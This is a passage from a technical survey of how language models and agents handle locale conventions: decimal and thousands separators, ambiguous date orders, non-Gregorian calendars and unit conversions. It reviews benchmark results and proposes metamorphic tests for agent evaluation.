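CSV files add a further problem because the comma usually separates columns too. If an agent writes 1234,56 into a comma-separated file without quotation marks, the importer will put 1234 in one column and 56 in the next. French and German files commonly use semicolons instead. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) imports a population table from the French statistics office with rows such as `2016;9;66 790`. Its import settings split columns at semicolons, specify the right character encoding and skip the first two rows,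 but they leave the space in 66 790. With these settings, pandas, a Python library for data tables, would load the column as text unless the user also specified the thousands separator.

The values in a column affect whether anyone notices a misread separator. Suppose a column contains 1.234, 2.500 and 12.750, with dots marking thousands. With default settings, pandas reads these as small decimal numbers. If the column also contains 980,50, pandas can't convert that entry and keeps the whole column as text, so the next calculation will probably fail. A spreadsheet of whole amounts is therefore a harder test than one with cents.

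### Arithmetic in six formats

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can calculate with numbers in unfamiliar notation. They wrote 500 arithmetic expressions, then removed 109 that every model got wrong in a trial and 55 that did not fit consistently into one of their formats. The remaining 336 covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with operands of one to eight digits. They rewrote each expression in six number formats and, for a separate experiment, in the digits of 20 other scripts.

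The tests covered four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) and five small ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B, Bloomz 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B). The models had no tools and were prompted to give only the answer.

When the researchers accepted answers in any notation, most of the large models handled formatted numbers nearly as well as plain ones. Some did at least as well with American separators as with none. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and did poorly in every format.

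Accuracy fell when the answer had to use the same format as the question. It was highest for American notation, second lowest for French and lowest for German. Reddy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to separate the effect of format from those of the operation, the prompt and the length of the numbers. The regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so a coefficient β multiplies the odds by e^β. For German notation, β is −2.259, which multiplies the odds by about 0.10.

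| Format | Share of formatted numbers in training text | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | baseline | 1 |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | −2.259 | 0.10 |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | −1.460 | 0.23 |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | −0.991 | 0.37 |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | −1.278 | 0.28 |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | −1.342 | 0.26 |

Cutting the odds of a correct answer to a tenth reduces accuracy by less than a factor of ten. If a model is right 95% of the time in American notation, its odds are 19 to 1. In German notation they fall to about 2 to 1, or roughly two-thirds accuracy. A model that starts at 80% accuracy falls below 30%.

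The paper also assigns each format to countries, and two labels do not match CLDR. It assigns the decimal point with a space to Russia and Ukraine, but both countries use a decimal comma. It assigns the decimal comma with an apostrophe to Switzerland, but CLDR's data for German in Switzerland combine the apostrophe with a decimal point. The results for these two formats show how models handle unusual combinations of marks, and testers shouldn't use those results to predict performance on Russian or Swiss documents.

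### Hints, examples and possible causes

Reddy and colleagues report that telling the models which marks separated decimals and thousands made little difference, while two worked examples raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. Their regression coefficients suggest a somewhat larger benefit from the hint. The baseline appears to be the condition that accepted any format. If so, requiring the input's format multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.45 without the hint and by 0.93 with it, so the hint about doubled the odds. With the examples, the factor was 5.4, so they must have helped with more than restoring the notation.

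*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* also found only a small benefit from stating the formatting rules in the prompt. It tested five models of up to about 8 billion parameters on English and German sentences. Adding the rules raised the average score for dates, times and numbers from 50.3% to 53.3%. Naming the exact locale, such as de_DE, improved 66 of 120 results and worsened 52. The best model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 92% on numbers when translating directly into German and 88% into English. These scores give one point for the value and one for the format, so they don't show how often the value was correct.

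One of the two causes Reddy and colleagues suggest for the failures they observed is tokenisation, the way a model splits text into the pieces it processes. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits numbers into single digits, whereas the other large models keep up to three digits together. The evidence is mixed, because Qwen3 4B also splits numbers into single digits and was the best of the small models, with peak accuracy comparable to the large models'.

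The other suggestion, about German notation, is that models may have seen few groups of digits separated by points in calculations, because many such groups in the sampled training text were IP addresses, the numerical addresses of computers on the internet. Rarity alone can't explain the result, since a decimal comma with an apostrophe as the thousands separator is even rarer and did less harm. Models may also mistake the German thousands separator for a decimal point. In 922.436,38 + 4.359, a model that reads the second number in the American way gets 922440.739 instead of 926795.38. That mistake is much less likely when the number is written as 4 359 or 4'359. The experiment did not compare these explanations.

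### What carries over to agents

An agent can use a tool for the calculation, so the models' weakness at arithmetic matters less, but the agent still has to read the operands and write the result. The test that accepted any notation more closely resembles reading a German invoice and passing a plain number to a payment tool, and most large models did well on it. The stricter test resembles adding a value to a text column in a German spreadsheet.

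Exact matching counts a correct value in the wrong notation as an error, so the stricter results look worse than they would in many tasks. It can distort multilingual scores in other ways too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an answer extractor that assumed a decimal point in every language, including French and German. But when Reddy and colleagues sorted the errors in their test by type, those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o were mostly wrong values in German notation, rather than correct values in the wrong notation. The categories do not distinguish misread operands from miscalculations, and only misread operands would still be a problem for an agent with a calculator.

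The instruction to round answers to three decimals also creates a problem for anyone reusing the design, because answers below a thousand become ambiguous if the checker accepts any notation. For example, 986,433 could mean either 986.433 or nearly a million. Rounding to two decimals would avoid this.

### Other digits

Many languages have their own digits. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, 1729 is written १७२९. CLDR distinguishes systems like this, which only replace the ten digits, from algorithmic ones such as Roman numerals, which need rules to build each number. A locale can have native digits but not use them by default. For example, Oracle's guide shows a Hindi number as 42,94,967.00.

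When the operands were in non-Western digits and the rest of the prompt was in English, the large models' accuracy on arithmetic fell by an average of 66 to 87%, depending on the model. Yet they could usually read the digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly converted 92% of the numbers to Western digits, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, and Llama 3.3 70B 77%. Naming the script in the prompt did not help, but a list matching each native digit with its Western equivalent helped most.

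Chinese had the largest penalty in the regression, with the odds multiplied by about 0.03. Digits may not be the cause, since the sample prompts spell the numbers out with characters for ten, hundred and ten thousand, a system CLDR classes as algorithmic.

The answer again had to be in the script of the question, so Western digits counted as wrong. In *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test of models that read Bengali land records, GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits on 97 of 107 documents, and the exact comparison marked those values wrong even when the numbers themselves were right.

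Agents seem to lose much less. Monjur and colleagues built websites that display local numerals. On these sites, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 86.4% of tasks in English, and its score fell by 1.5 points in Hindi and 3.7 in Bengali. GPT-6 Luna completed 83.6% in English, and its score fell by 8.9 points in Hindi and 11.2 in Bengali. The language and currency changed along with the digits, so it is unclear how much of these losses the digits caused. The tasks also required little arithmetic compared with Reddy and colleagues' test, and the sites' forms accepted both kinds of digits where possible.

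Tools also differ in which digits and separators they accept. Python's `float` converts १७२९ correctly but rejects the Persian decimal mark ٫. JavaScript's `Number` function accepts neither. Browsers can handle both in form fields. A Firefox test, in the source code on Searchfox, enters 123456.78 in British, Persian, French and German notation and checks that the stored value is the same each time. This metamorphic relation covers both separators and digits, and a tester could apply it to an agent that fills in the same form.

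### Invoices and scanned tables

Tests on business documents are closer to agents' work, but they rarely isolate separators. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small on 2,400 synthetic invoices. The models only had to return the fields as structured text. With examples from three invoice layouts, Gemini's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly reported fields, reached up to 97.6%. The researchers standardised the strings before comparing them and left separating format errors from other errors to future work. Energy and power rates were among the most difficult fields for both models. Such rates often have several decimals, but the paper attributes the difficulty to rare labels, ambiguous meanings and poor conversion of the page layout. Its results can't show whether separators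 contributed.

An agent may also receive a number that another program misread when extracting it from a scan. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates this extraction step on 4,317 pages. Its scoring policy treats 1250 in place of 1,250 as harmless but requires a deduction of at least ten points out of 100 when an inserted decimal point turns 35 into 3.5. An early version of the metric often treated the inserted point as a change of wording and made the required deduction in only 56% of 45 test tables. A revised comparison rule raised this to 98%. In a locale test, if the extraction program drops the comma from 1.234,56, the agent receives 1.23456, and the tester should not blame the agent for misreading a separator it never received.

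## Date formats

A swapped day and month is harder to notice than a misread thousands separator, because the result looks like any other date and the totals on the invoice still add up. A misread separator makes an amount a thousand times too large or too small, which somebody will probably notice.

### Three orders

| Order | 3 April 2027 | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Day, month, year | 03/04/2027 or 03.04.2027 | United Kingdom, Germany |
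| Month, day, year | 04/03/2027 | United States |
| Year, month, day | 2027-04-03 or 2027年4月3日 | ISO 8601, China |

When a date starts with a four-digit year, the month nearly always comes next. When the year comes last, the reader has to work out which of the other two numbers is the month. Dots between the numbers suggest a German or other European writer, but slashes are normal in both Britain and the United States.

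Two-digit years make dates more ambiguous. The date 01/02/03 could be 1 February 2003, 2 January 2003 or 3 February 2001. The century may also be unclear. Python's standard date parser assigns 00 to 68 to the 2000s and 69 to 99 to the 1900s, so it turns a birth date of 14/06/52 into 14 June 2052.

### How many dates can swap silently

In a 365-day year, 144 dates (12 × 12) have a day number of 12 or less. Twelve of them (01/01, 02/02 and so on up to 12/12) read the same in both orders. The other 132, or 36% of the year, become a different valid date if a reader swaps the day and the month. The remaining 221 dates have a day number of 13 or more, so swapping them gives an impossible month.

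The resulting error ranges from 27 days (2 March confused with 3 February) to 323 days (12 January confused with 1 December). Half of the 132 dates move earlier and half later, so an agent with this fault will pay some suppliers early and others late.

Including the weekday settles most of these cases. "Saturday 03/04/2027" must mean 3 April, because 4 March 2027 is a Thursday. In a 365-day year, the weekday leaves both readings possible for only 12 of the 132 ambiguous dates, such as 7 November and 11 July, which always fall on the same day of the week.

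The 36% figure assumes that every day of the year is equally common. If rents are due on the first of each month, the day and month can be swapped without producing an invalid date in 11 of the 12 due dates, but this can't happen with bills due on the last day of the month. A tester should therefore choose dates from the 132 and keep a few others as controls. If the agent also gets a control such as 25 March wrong, date order is probably not the cause.

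### Inferring the order from other dates

The date 25/03/2027 can only be day first. If the same person or program wrote the whole column, 03/04/2027 in that column is day first too. A date doesn't show the order if its day is 12 or lower, which is true of 144 days in a 365-day year, including the twelve, such as 05/05, that read the same either way. If dates are spread evenly over the year, the probability that none of n independent dates shows the order is (144/365)ⁿ. That is about 39% for one date, 6% for three, 1% for five and 1 in 11,000 for ten.

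Real columns often contain less evidence than this. The rent dates from 01/01/2027 to 01/12/2027 include no day above 12, so an agent can read them month first as the first twelve days of January. The only clue to the error is that rent isn't normally paid daily. A daily log that starts on 1 April has no day above 12 until its thirteenth row, so an agent that reads only the first five rows to learn the layout will miss that evidence.

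The inference can also go wrong when the evidence is there:

- A list may combine entries from two offices. A London entry of 25/03/2027 does not show how the New York office wrote 04/05/2027.
- An earlier import may have changed some of the dates. When Excel with US settings opens a day-first file, it keeps 25/03/2027 as text but stores 03/04/2027 as 4 March. An agent that reads the stored values must work out from the text entry that the others need swapping back.
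- With a two-digit year, 25/03/27 could be 25 March 2027 or, in year-first order, 27 March 2025.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit method for test sets, uses pattern-based detectors to count date conventions, giving 04/21/2025 and 21/04/2025 as examples. A pattern alone can distinguish these two because 21 can't be a month, but it can't classify 03/04/2025, where either 03 or 04 could be the month.

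An agent may let a tool infer the date format. The function `to_datetime` in the Python library pandas converts a column of text to dates and, according to its documentation, does not assume day-first order by default. Older versions could parse each row separately. *PDEP-4*, the proposal to change this, warned that the parser might silently switch format between rows. A column with 12/04/2027 and 13/04/2027 could then become 4 December and 13 April. Since version 2.0, pandas has guessed one format and applied it to the whole column. It guesses the format from the first non-empty value, according to a copy of the source code published by Dask, a related project.

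| Day-first column | Result with default settings |
|---|---|
| 25/03/2027, 03/04/2027 | both correct |
| 03/04/2027, 25/03/2027 | error at the second row |
| 03/04/2027, 05/04/2027 | 4 March and 4 May, without an error |

The first two columns hold the same dates in a different order, so one simple metamorphic test is to reverse the rows, run the agent again and check that every invoice keeps its date. The error in the second column is useful because it prompts the agent to recheck the dates. If the agent instead sets pandas to replace unreadable dates with blanks, it loses 25 March and records 3 April as 4 March.

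### How models handle different notations

In early tests, date notation greatly affected accuracy. *DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) put 190 questions to 12 models that are now obsolete and graded the answers by hand. The models answered 57% correctly when dates were written like "1616, April 23" but only 31% when they were written as the year and the day of the year, like "1616/113".

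Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, studied one possible cause, the way tokenisers cut up dates. A tokeniser may split 20250312 into 202, 503 and 12, so that no piece contains the whole year or the month on its own. The researchers measure the damage with a date fragmentation ratio:

F = 0.10 s + 0.10 d + 0.05 (N − N_b) + 0.30 θ

Here s is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and d is 1 if it loses a separator. N is the number of pieces, and N_b is the number in an ideal split. θ is one minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of pieces, so it is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common. For 10271606 (27 October 1606 in American order), the ideal split is 10, 27, 1606, but GPT-4o's tokeniser produces 102, 716, 06. The number of pieces is the same and there is no separator to lose, so only s and θ contribute. Both are 1, because the tokeniser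 breaks up the parts of the date and no piece matches, so F = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

The benchmark has 6,500 questions, made by rewriting dates in several formats. The models tested were mostly open ones with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, and had no tools. They correctly judged whether two notations meant the same day 88 to 97% of the time, although they could have got some of these yes-or-no questions right by guessing. They scored only 24 to 65% on adding and subtracting days, but an agent can use code for that arithmetic.

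More fragmentation went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.61 across models and historical periods and −0.42 across models and formats. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell ten points when the separators were removed, from 71.2% on DD/MM/YYYY to 61.2% on DDMMYYYY. However, the scores by format look unreliable. Qwen's results on the three formats without separators are 46.50, 50.25 and 51.98, and another table gives the same numbers for a smaller Qwen model on three historical periods. Phi's results match another Qwen model's in the same way. This looks like a copying error, so the ten-point drop is weak evidence.

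*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a follow-up that covers more languages, presents the benchmark MultiTempBench. It consists of 750 English questions on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, plus their translations into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. Each question appears in four date formats in every language, for a total of 15,000 examples. The paper tests 20 models without tools. GPT-4o averaged 62.7%, with 71.3% in Arabic, 54.3% in English and 51.7% in Hausa. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% in English and 41.3% in Hausa.

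Fragmentation seems to matter mainly in languages with little training text. In date arithmetic, its correlation with accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. A regression on 285,000 answers showed a similar pattern, with a coefficient for fragmentation of −0.126 in Arabic and Hausa and close to zero (0.009) in English, German and Chinese. In those three languages, a better predictor of accuracy was how regularly the model's internal representations ordered the years. These are correlations, but they suggest that tokenisation is not the main problem when an agent switches between English and German invoices.

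The published accuracy figures combine all four formats in each language, so they don't show how much a change of format lowers accuracy. They may also reflect more than skill with dates, since Qwen3 14B scored 19.0% in English while Qwen3 4B scored 54.7%.

In *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs*, Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues (2026) instead changed the language and kept the date notation the same. Their questions used ISO dates in all ten languages, and the models had to answer in ISO format without tools or written reasoning. On tasks that required calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored from 90.3% in Hindi to 99.0% in German, with 94.9% in English. All eight models followed the required format more than 99% of the time. An agent filling in an ISO date field will therefore almost always supply a value the tool accepts, though it may be the wrong day.

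### Irregular dates

People also write dates in ways that fit no standard format. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) generates strings such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" and asks models to convert them to ISO 8601 without tools. The month is always a name or an abbreviation, because the generator excludes dates such as 03/04/2024. It also excludes two-digit years.

Each commercial model had to convert 100 strings under eight prompts. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5 got 89 to 98% correct, Claude Opus 4.1 70 to 92%, and GPT-4o-mini 62 to 75%. Newer models have replaced all three. Irregular notation also appears easy to learn. After training on 50,000 examples, a model with half a billion parameters converted every new string correctly, though the new strings came from the same generator as the training examples.

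Rule-based parsers did much worse on 1,000 such strings. The best, Python's dateparser, got 36% right. Another Python library, dateutil, got 12%, or 28% when allowed to skip parts it did not recognise. These programs compare the text with a fixed list of templates, and they failed on unusual separators such as a vertical bar, on endings such as the "nd" in 22nd, and on hours without minutes. Most of these failures would be visible. But the JavaScript parser chrono-node, which got none right, replaced unusual years such as 3392 with the current year, producing a valid but wrong date.

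The comparison exaggerates the advantage of models over parsers in ordinary work, because the strings combine several oddities at once and the parsers ran with default settings. When a column uses one known format, a parser given that format makes no such mistakes. An agent can identify the format itself and then parse the column with code.

A response containing several ISO dates also counted as correct if any one of them was right. Gaere and von Wangenheim acknowledge that this inflates accuracy compared with real uses that need a single answer.

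### Other calendars

A tester can also express the same day in a different calendar. The canonical value is still an ISO date, and the payment date should still not change.

| Calendar | 3 July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Thai Buddhist | 3 July 2566 |
| Japanese era | 3 July, Reiwa 5 |
| Islamic, as used in Saudi Arabia | 15 Dhu al-Hijjah 1444 |
| Chinese lunar | 16th day of the fifth month |

The Thai and Japanese calendars differ from the Gregorian one only in the year. An agent converts a Thai year by subtracting 543 and a Reiwa year by adding 2018. If it forgets to convert a Thai year, the payment is dated more than five centuries in the future, and most payment systems would reject it. The same mistake is harder to detect with the Japanese calendar, the subject of *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025), because the date in the table, written as 05/07/03, looks like 3 July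 2005.

The Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars have different months as well, so an agent needs a conversion table or a library. Even with one, an Islamic date may not identify a single day, because countries can start a month on different days. In June 2023, Dhu al-Hijjah began a day later in Pakistan than in Saudi Arabia, so the 15th was 4 July in Pakistan and 3 July in Saudi Arabia. Unless the document shows which version applies, a one-day difference is not a fault.

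MultiTempBench used software to convert dates to the Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars and had native speakers check the results. It reports that accuracy collapses in rarer calendars, but the combined scores don't show by how much. Most rows in its table of sample formats show 3 July 2023, but the Hausa example is 3 Ramadan 1445, which fell in March 2024, and the Chinese one is the ninth day of the sixth month, which was 26 July. These examples may only be meant to illustrate the formats. If a tester used them as a source run and a follow-up run, though, a correct agent would fail, so every generated date should be converted back to check it before the test.

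### Benchmarks that accept both readings

*Date Fragments* includes the question "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?" It accepts both 18 November 1997, which is right if 5/4 means 5 April, and 17 December 1997, which is right if it means 4 May. *Date Fragments* instructs its grading model to accept any valid interpretation of an ambiguous date, and MultiTempBench uses the same instructions.

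That is fair to a model that has only the question to go on. But a model gets the same score whether it always reads dates month first, always reads them day first, or picks at random. An agent has to enter one date in the payment order, and if the supplier meant the other one, the payment is wrong. PRIMETIME avoids the problem by leaving out ambiguous dates. So none of these three benchmarks measures how often a model swaps the day and the month.

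On some questions, a model can also misread the date and still answer correctly. *Date Fragments* asks which team a footballer played for on 06/10/1990 and counts one answer as correct. If he was at the same club in June and October, both readings give that answer. In an agent test, the final state has to depend on the exact day, so that a misread date changes the result.

A better scheme would let the model report the ambiguity. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark on calendar and clock conventions, permits five forms of answer, including an abstention and a pair of alternatives. The same forms would suit an ambiguous due date. Small open models did poorly on the benchmark. Gemma-2-9B used a permitted form 96.4% of the time but was right only 26.8% of the time.

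### An agent experiment that includes dates

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* tested agents on tasks reworded in ways that included changing the date format. It used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each model ran in two agent designs, with and without simulated tool faults, and did every task twice in each setting. Gupta compared the original wording with two levels of change. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the stronger level of change, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to about 88.8%.

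The experiment does not show whether date formats caused these losses, because the lighter level combined new date formats with synonyms and a different order of requirements. The stronger level added irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and paraphrases. The steepest drop came at the lighter level, but any of its three changes could have caused it. To isolate the effect of date formats, Gupta would have needed runs in which only the date format changed. The paper lists date format among its kinds of change, but assigns it to the lighter level only in the description of the experiment, not in the formal definition of the two levels.

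The sample is also small. Each model had 480 runs split across three levels of wording, or 160 per level, so Gemini's result corresponds to a drop from 155 successes to 141. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so two tasks that failed every time at the stronger level would be enough to explain the 14 extra failures.

Gupta's description of the failures does not suggest that dates caused them either. In travel tasks, agents failed to provide payment information, and in support tasks they sometimes closed tickets they should have passed on. Without tool faults, the simpler agent design succeeded in 100% of scheduling tasks, where the date matters most. *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual agent benchmark, would not isolate date errors either, because it groups them with errors in numbers, currencies, units and forms of address.

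The published sample tasks would also be poor tests of date order. One asks for a meeting on 1 January, which is the same date whether the day or the month comes first. The other asks for the cheapest flight on 5 January, and both flights in the database leave that day. An agent that searched for 1 May would find nothing and could try again. If the tester added a flight on 1 May, the same mistake would produce a confirmed booking for the wrong day.

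## Measurement units

Unlike a change of number format, a change of unit changes the number itself, so an agent that enters a weight of 20 kg in a field for pounds has to calculate the new value.

Unit errors are also harder to notice than misread thousands separators. An agent that enters kilometres in a field for miles makes the distance only 1.6 times too long, so the result will usually look reasonable. The size of the error often identifies the mistake. If the correct entry for 12 km is 7.46 miles, an entry of 12 means the agent didn't convert, and an entry of 19.3 means it multiplied instead of dividing.

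### How the number changes

| Quantity | Source run | Follow-up run | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 km | 7.46 miles | divide by 1.609344 |
| Floor area | 20 m² | 215 sq ft | multiply by 3.28084² (about 10.76) |
| Price by weight | €4.00 per kg | €1.81 per pound | divide by 2.20462 |
| Temperature | 20 °C | 68 °F | multiply by 1.8, then add 32 |
| Rise in temperature | 10 °C | 18 °F | multiply by 1.8 |
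| Fuel consumption | 8 L/100 km | 29.4 US mpg | divide 235.215 by the value |

Lengths and weights convert by a constant factor, so rankings and ratios stay the same, and totals and averages convert by that factor too. An agent should therefore get the same total whether it converts before or after adding. Areas convert by the square of the length factor, so an agent that multiplies 20 m² by 3.28 will report a room of 66 square feet instead of 215. To convert a price per kilogram to a price per pound, an agent must divide by 2.205 rather than multiply, because a pound is less than a kilogram and costs less. Multiplying €4.00 by 2.205 gives €8.82 per pound, nearly five times the correct price.

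Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zero points, so the offset of 32 applies when converting a reading but not when converting a difference between two readings. If a freezer warms from −20 to −10 °C, the Fahrenheit reading goes from −4 to 14, a rise of 18 °F. An agent that applies the full formula to the 10-degree rise will report 50 °F. Percentage changes also depend on the scale. Warming from 10 to 20 °C doubles the Celsius reading, but the Fahrenheit reading goes from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%. Testers should therefore avoid tasks that ask for a percentage change in temperature.

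Litres per 100 km measure fuel per distance and miles per gallon measure distance per fuel, so converting between them takes a reciprocal and reverses the order of the values. A car that uses 5 L/100 km gets 47.0 mpg, and one that uses 10 L/100 km gets 23.5 mpg. An agent that sorts the column in ascending order and takes the top row will pick the most economical car in the metric run and the least economical one in the mpg run. The conversion also turns a maximum of 8 L/100 km into a minimum of 29.4 mpg.

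The conversion doesn't preserve simple means either. If these two cars drive the same distance, they use 7.5 L/100 km on average, which is 31.4 mpg, but the simple mean of 47.0 and 23.5 mpg is 35.3. An agent that always takes the simple mean will be right in the metric run and wrong in the follow-up run. The change of unit exposes a fault in its calculation method, even though it read every number and unit correctly.

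### Names that stand for two units

A US gallon is 3.785 litres and an imperial gallon is 4.546, about 20% more. A car that uses 8 L/100 km is therefore listed at 29.4 mpg in an American brochure and 35.3 in a British one. If a company's policy requires at least 40 mpg, the limit is 5.9 L/100 km with US gallons and 7.1 with imperial ones, so a car that uses 6.5 meets only the imperial limit. A policy in English that gives no clue to its country is an undetermined case. A price in pounds sterling or a British address would be a locale signal for the imperial gallon.

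Tons have the same problem. The American short ton is 907 kg, the British long ton is 1,016 kg and the metric ton is 1,000 kg. An ordinary pound is 454 grams, but dealers in precious metals may use the troy pound of 373 grams. The pound can also be a unit of force. In these cases, each reading gives a believable value, so a misreading is a silent error.

### Limits and rounding

An agent that rounds before comparing can get a decision near a limit wrong. If a pharmacy accepts medicine only at or below 8 °C, a reading of 47 °F (8.33 °C) is too warm, but an agent that rounds it to 8 °C will accept the medicine. Rounding can also change a ranking. A depot 12.4 miles away is closer than one 20 km (12.43 miles) away, but an agent that rounds the second distance to 12 miles will rank the second depot as closer. The distances differ by only 44 metres, so a task like this tests little besides rounding.

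The tester's own script for generating variants can cause the same trouble. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis with language models, has rules to prevent this. The generator must convert every value in a column, update the header to match and leave the question unchanged. It must avoid rounding that changes the order of values or moves a value across a threshold, and it must check the result by converting it back. The rules exclude exchange rates and columns with no stated unit.

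*TrustDABench* also requires that the answer change if someone ignores the conversion. "Which parcel is heaviest?" fails this requirement because the heaviest parcel is the same in kilograms and pounds, so an agent that never reads the header will pass. A question about each parcel's share of the total weight also fails, because the unit cancels out. "Which parcels weigh more than 30 kg?" is a better test. A 25 kg parcel becomes 55.1 in the converted column, and an agent that ignores the header will list it by mistake.

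### Recalling facts in another unit

*On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of units and language models, and it tested recall. It asked seven open models for facts in units that people seldom use for those facts. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and 7B, and Aya Expanse 32B and 8B. The models had no tools, and in the main experiment they had to reply with only a number.

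| Data set | Facts | Default unit | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person in 2021 | 148 | US dollar | 111 currencies |
| Food prices in 76 countries | 2,413 | kilogram | 9 units of weight |
| Food prices in the United States | 369 | pound | 9 units of weight |
| Distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan | 3,120 | kilometre | 9 units of length |
| Distances between US cities | 780 | mile | 9 units of length |

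The default is the unit the models used most often when the prompt didn't specify one. They gave GDP in dollars 80% of the time and in the country's own currency 17% of the time. For food, they always used pounds for the United States and kilograms elsewhere. Distances were mixed only for the United States, with 73% in miles and 27% in kilometres.

The researchers then named the unit in the prompt and measured how far each estimate was from the truth. For a true value y and an estimate p, converted to the same unit, the deviation is

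d = min(|p − y| / y, 1)

and the score is 100 × (1 − the average of d). A score of 76 means that the estimates were off by 24% on average. Because d cannot exceed 1, an estimate of double the true value scores zero, as does anything higher.

The default unit scored best in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and data set. In 22 of these, its lead over the second-best unit was statistically significant. But the losses varied widely, even within one model and between two common units. These are the scores of Llama 3.3 70B:

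| Data set | Default unit | Other common unit |
|---|---|---|
| Food prices in 76 countries | 57 (kilogram) | 29 (pound) |
| Food prices in the United States | 73 (pound) | 75 (kilogram) |
| Distances in four countries | 75 (kilometre) | 71 (mile) |
| Distances in the United States | 95 (mile) | 91 (kilometre) |

The scoring probably exaggerates the drop from 57 to 29, the most striking result. If a model gives the exact price per kilogram as the price per pound, its answer is 2.2 times too high and scores zero. If it instead gives a US price per pound as the price per kilogram, its answer is 55% too low and still scores 45. This may also explain why Llama 3.3 70B scored 46 with the peittha, a Burmese unit of 1.63 kg, even though the peittha presumably appears in far less text than the pound. A price per kilogram given as a price per peittha is only 39% too low.

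For GDP, every model did best in dollars. The models averaged 63 in dollars, 53 in euros, 39 in the country's own currency and about 1 in Sudanese pounds. Models with at least 70 billion parameters averaged 43 with the currencies of high-income countries, which the paper describes as 34% better than with the currencies of low-income countries. Writing the prompt in the matching language didn't remove the gap. Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars with Korean prompts, and 57 points lower in lira than in dollars with Turkish prompts.

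Reasoning in steps removed most of the loss in the large models. Bui and colleagues prompted this reasoning either by asking separately for the fact in the default unit, the conversion rate and the converted result, or by asking the model to explain its answer before giving the number.

| | Without reasoning | With either kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, currencies | 72% below the default unit | within 1% of it |
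| Large models, weights and lengths | 29 to 73% below | 4 to 9% below |
| Smaller models, all data sets | 33 to 77% below | 14 to 50% below |

The longer answers raised the cost of running the large models by 180 to 302%. The baseline is always the default unit without reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if the model also reasoned about questions in the default unit.

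These scores are weak evidence of how often an agent will get a conversion wrong. The models had to recall a price or distance and the conversion factor, then calculate without tools. An agent usually finds the quantity in a file and can convert it with one line of code, and the paper acknowledges that conversion tools would do better. The scores are more relevant when an agent estimates something from memory, for example to judge whether a price per pound on an invoice is plausible.

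### Choosing the user's unit

An agent that converts units perfectly still has to decide which unit the user wants. Miao and colleagues found that models could identify a user's country and still answer in the wrong unit. Their test resembles a set of source and follow-up runs. They wrote conversation templates about images and filled in each one with clues for up to ten countries. In one template, the user asks whether a lamp suits a 120-volt supply in the United States version, or a 230-volt supply in the French version, and later asks for the size of the room. The image and the final question are the same in every version.

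Some clues are themselves conventions, such as a temperature unit or a date format. A user who remarks that it feels like 75 °F should get a distance in feet, and one who dates an old tractor to 15/09/1952 should get its speed in kilometres per hour. The conversations are divided into six levels, which range from no clue, through one or two clues, to a plain statement such as "I am from France". Each level has 3,672 conversations in which the user asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price.

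With two clues, the best models named the country almost perfectly but chose the right unit less often. Stating the country outright narrowed this gap for every model except Llama 3.2 11B. The prompt already asked for an answer that suited the user's cultural background, but adding an instruction to work out the background first and then answer helped most. With it, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the larger open models nearly closed the gap, while the smaller ones did not. The models' written reasoning may explain this difference, since the smallest Gemma-4 model explicitly based its choice of unit on the user's country in 3% of cases and the largest did so in 93%.

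The averages are hard to interpret because most of the ten countries use metric units. A program that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations, according to the paper's list of accepted units. Without clues, the models were right in only about 30 to 60%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that they mostly defaulted to metric units and dollars. Testers can better judge whether a model adapts by looking at the American conversations separately.

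People didn't always adapt either. The researchers recruited people who had lived in the countries concerned and asked them to answer in the chatbot's place. Participants chose the expected unit 91% of the time in conversations set in their own country, but non-American participants chose it only 75% of the time when the user was American.

The test scored only the unit, so "40 °F" counted as correct for an American user even if the thermometer showed 40 °C, which is 104 °F.

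### Units between programs

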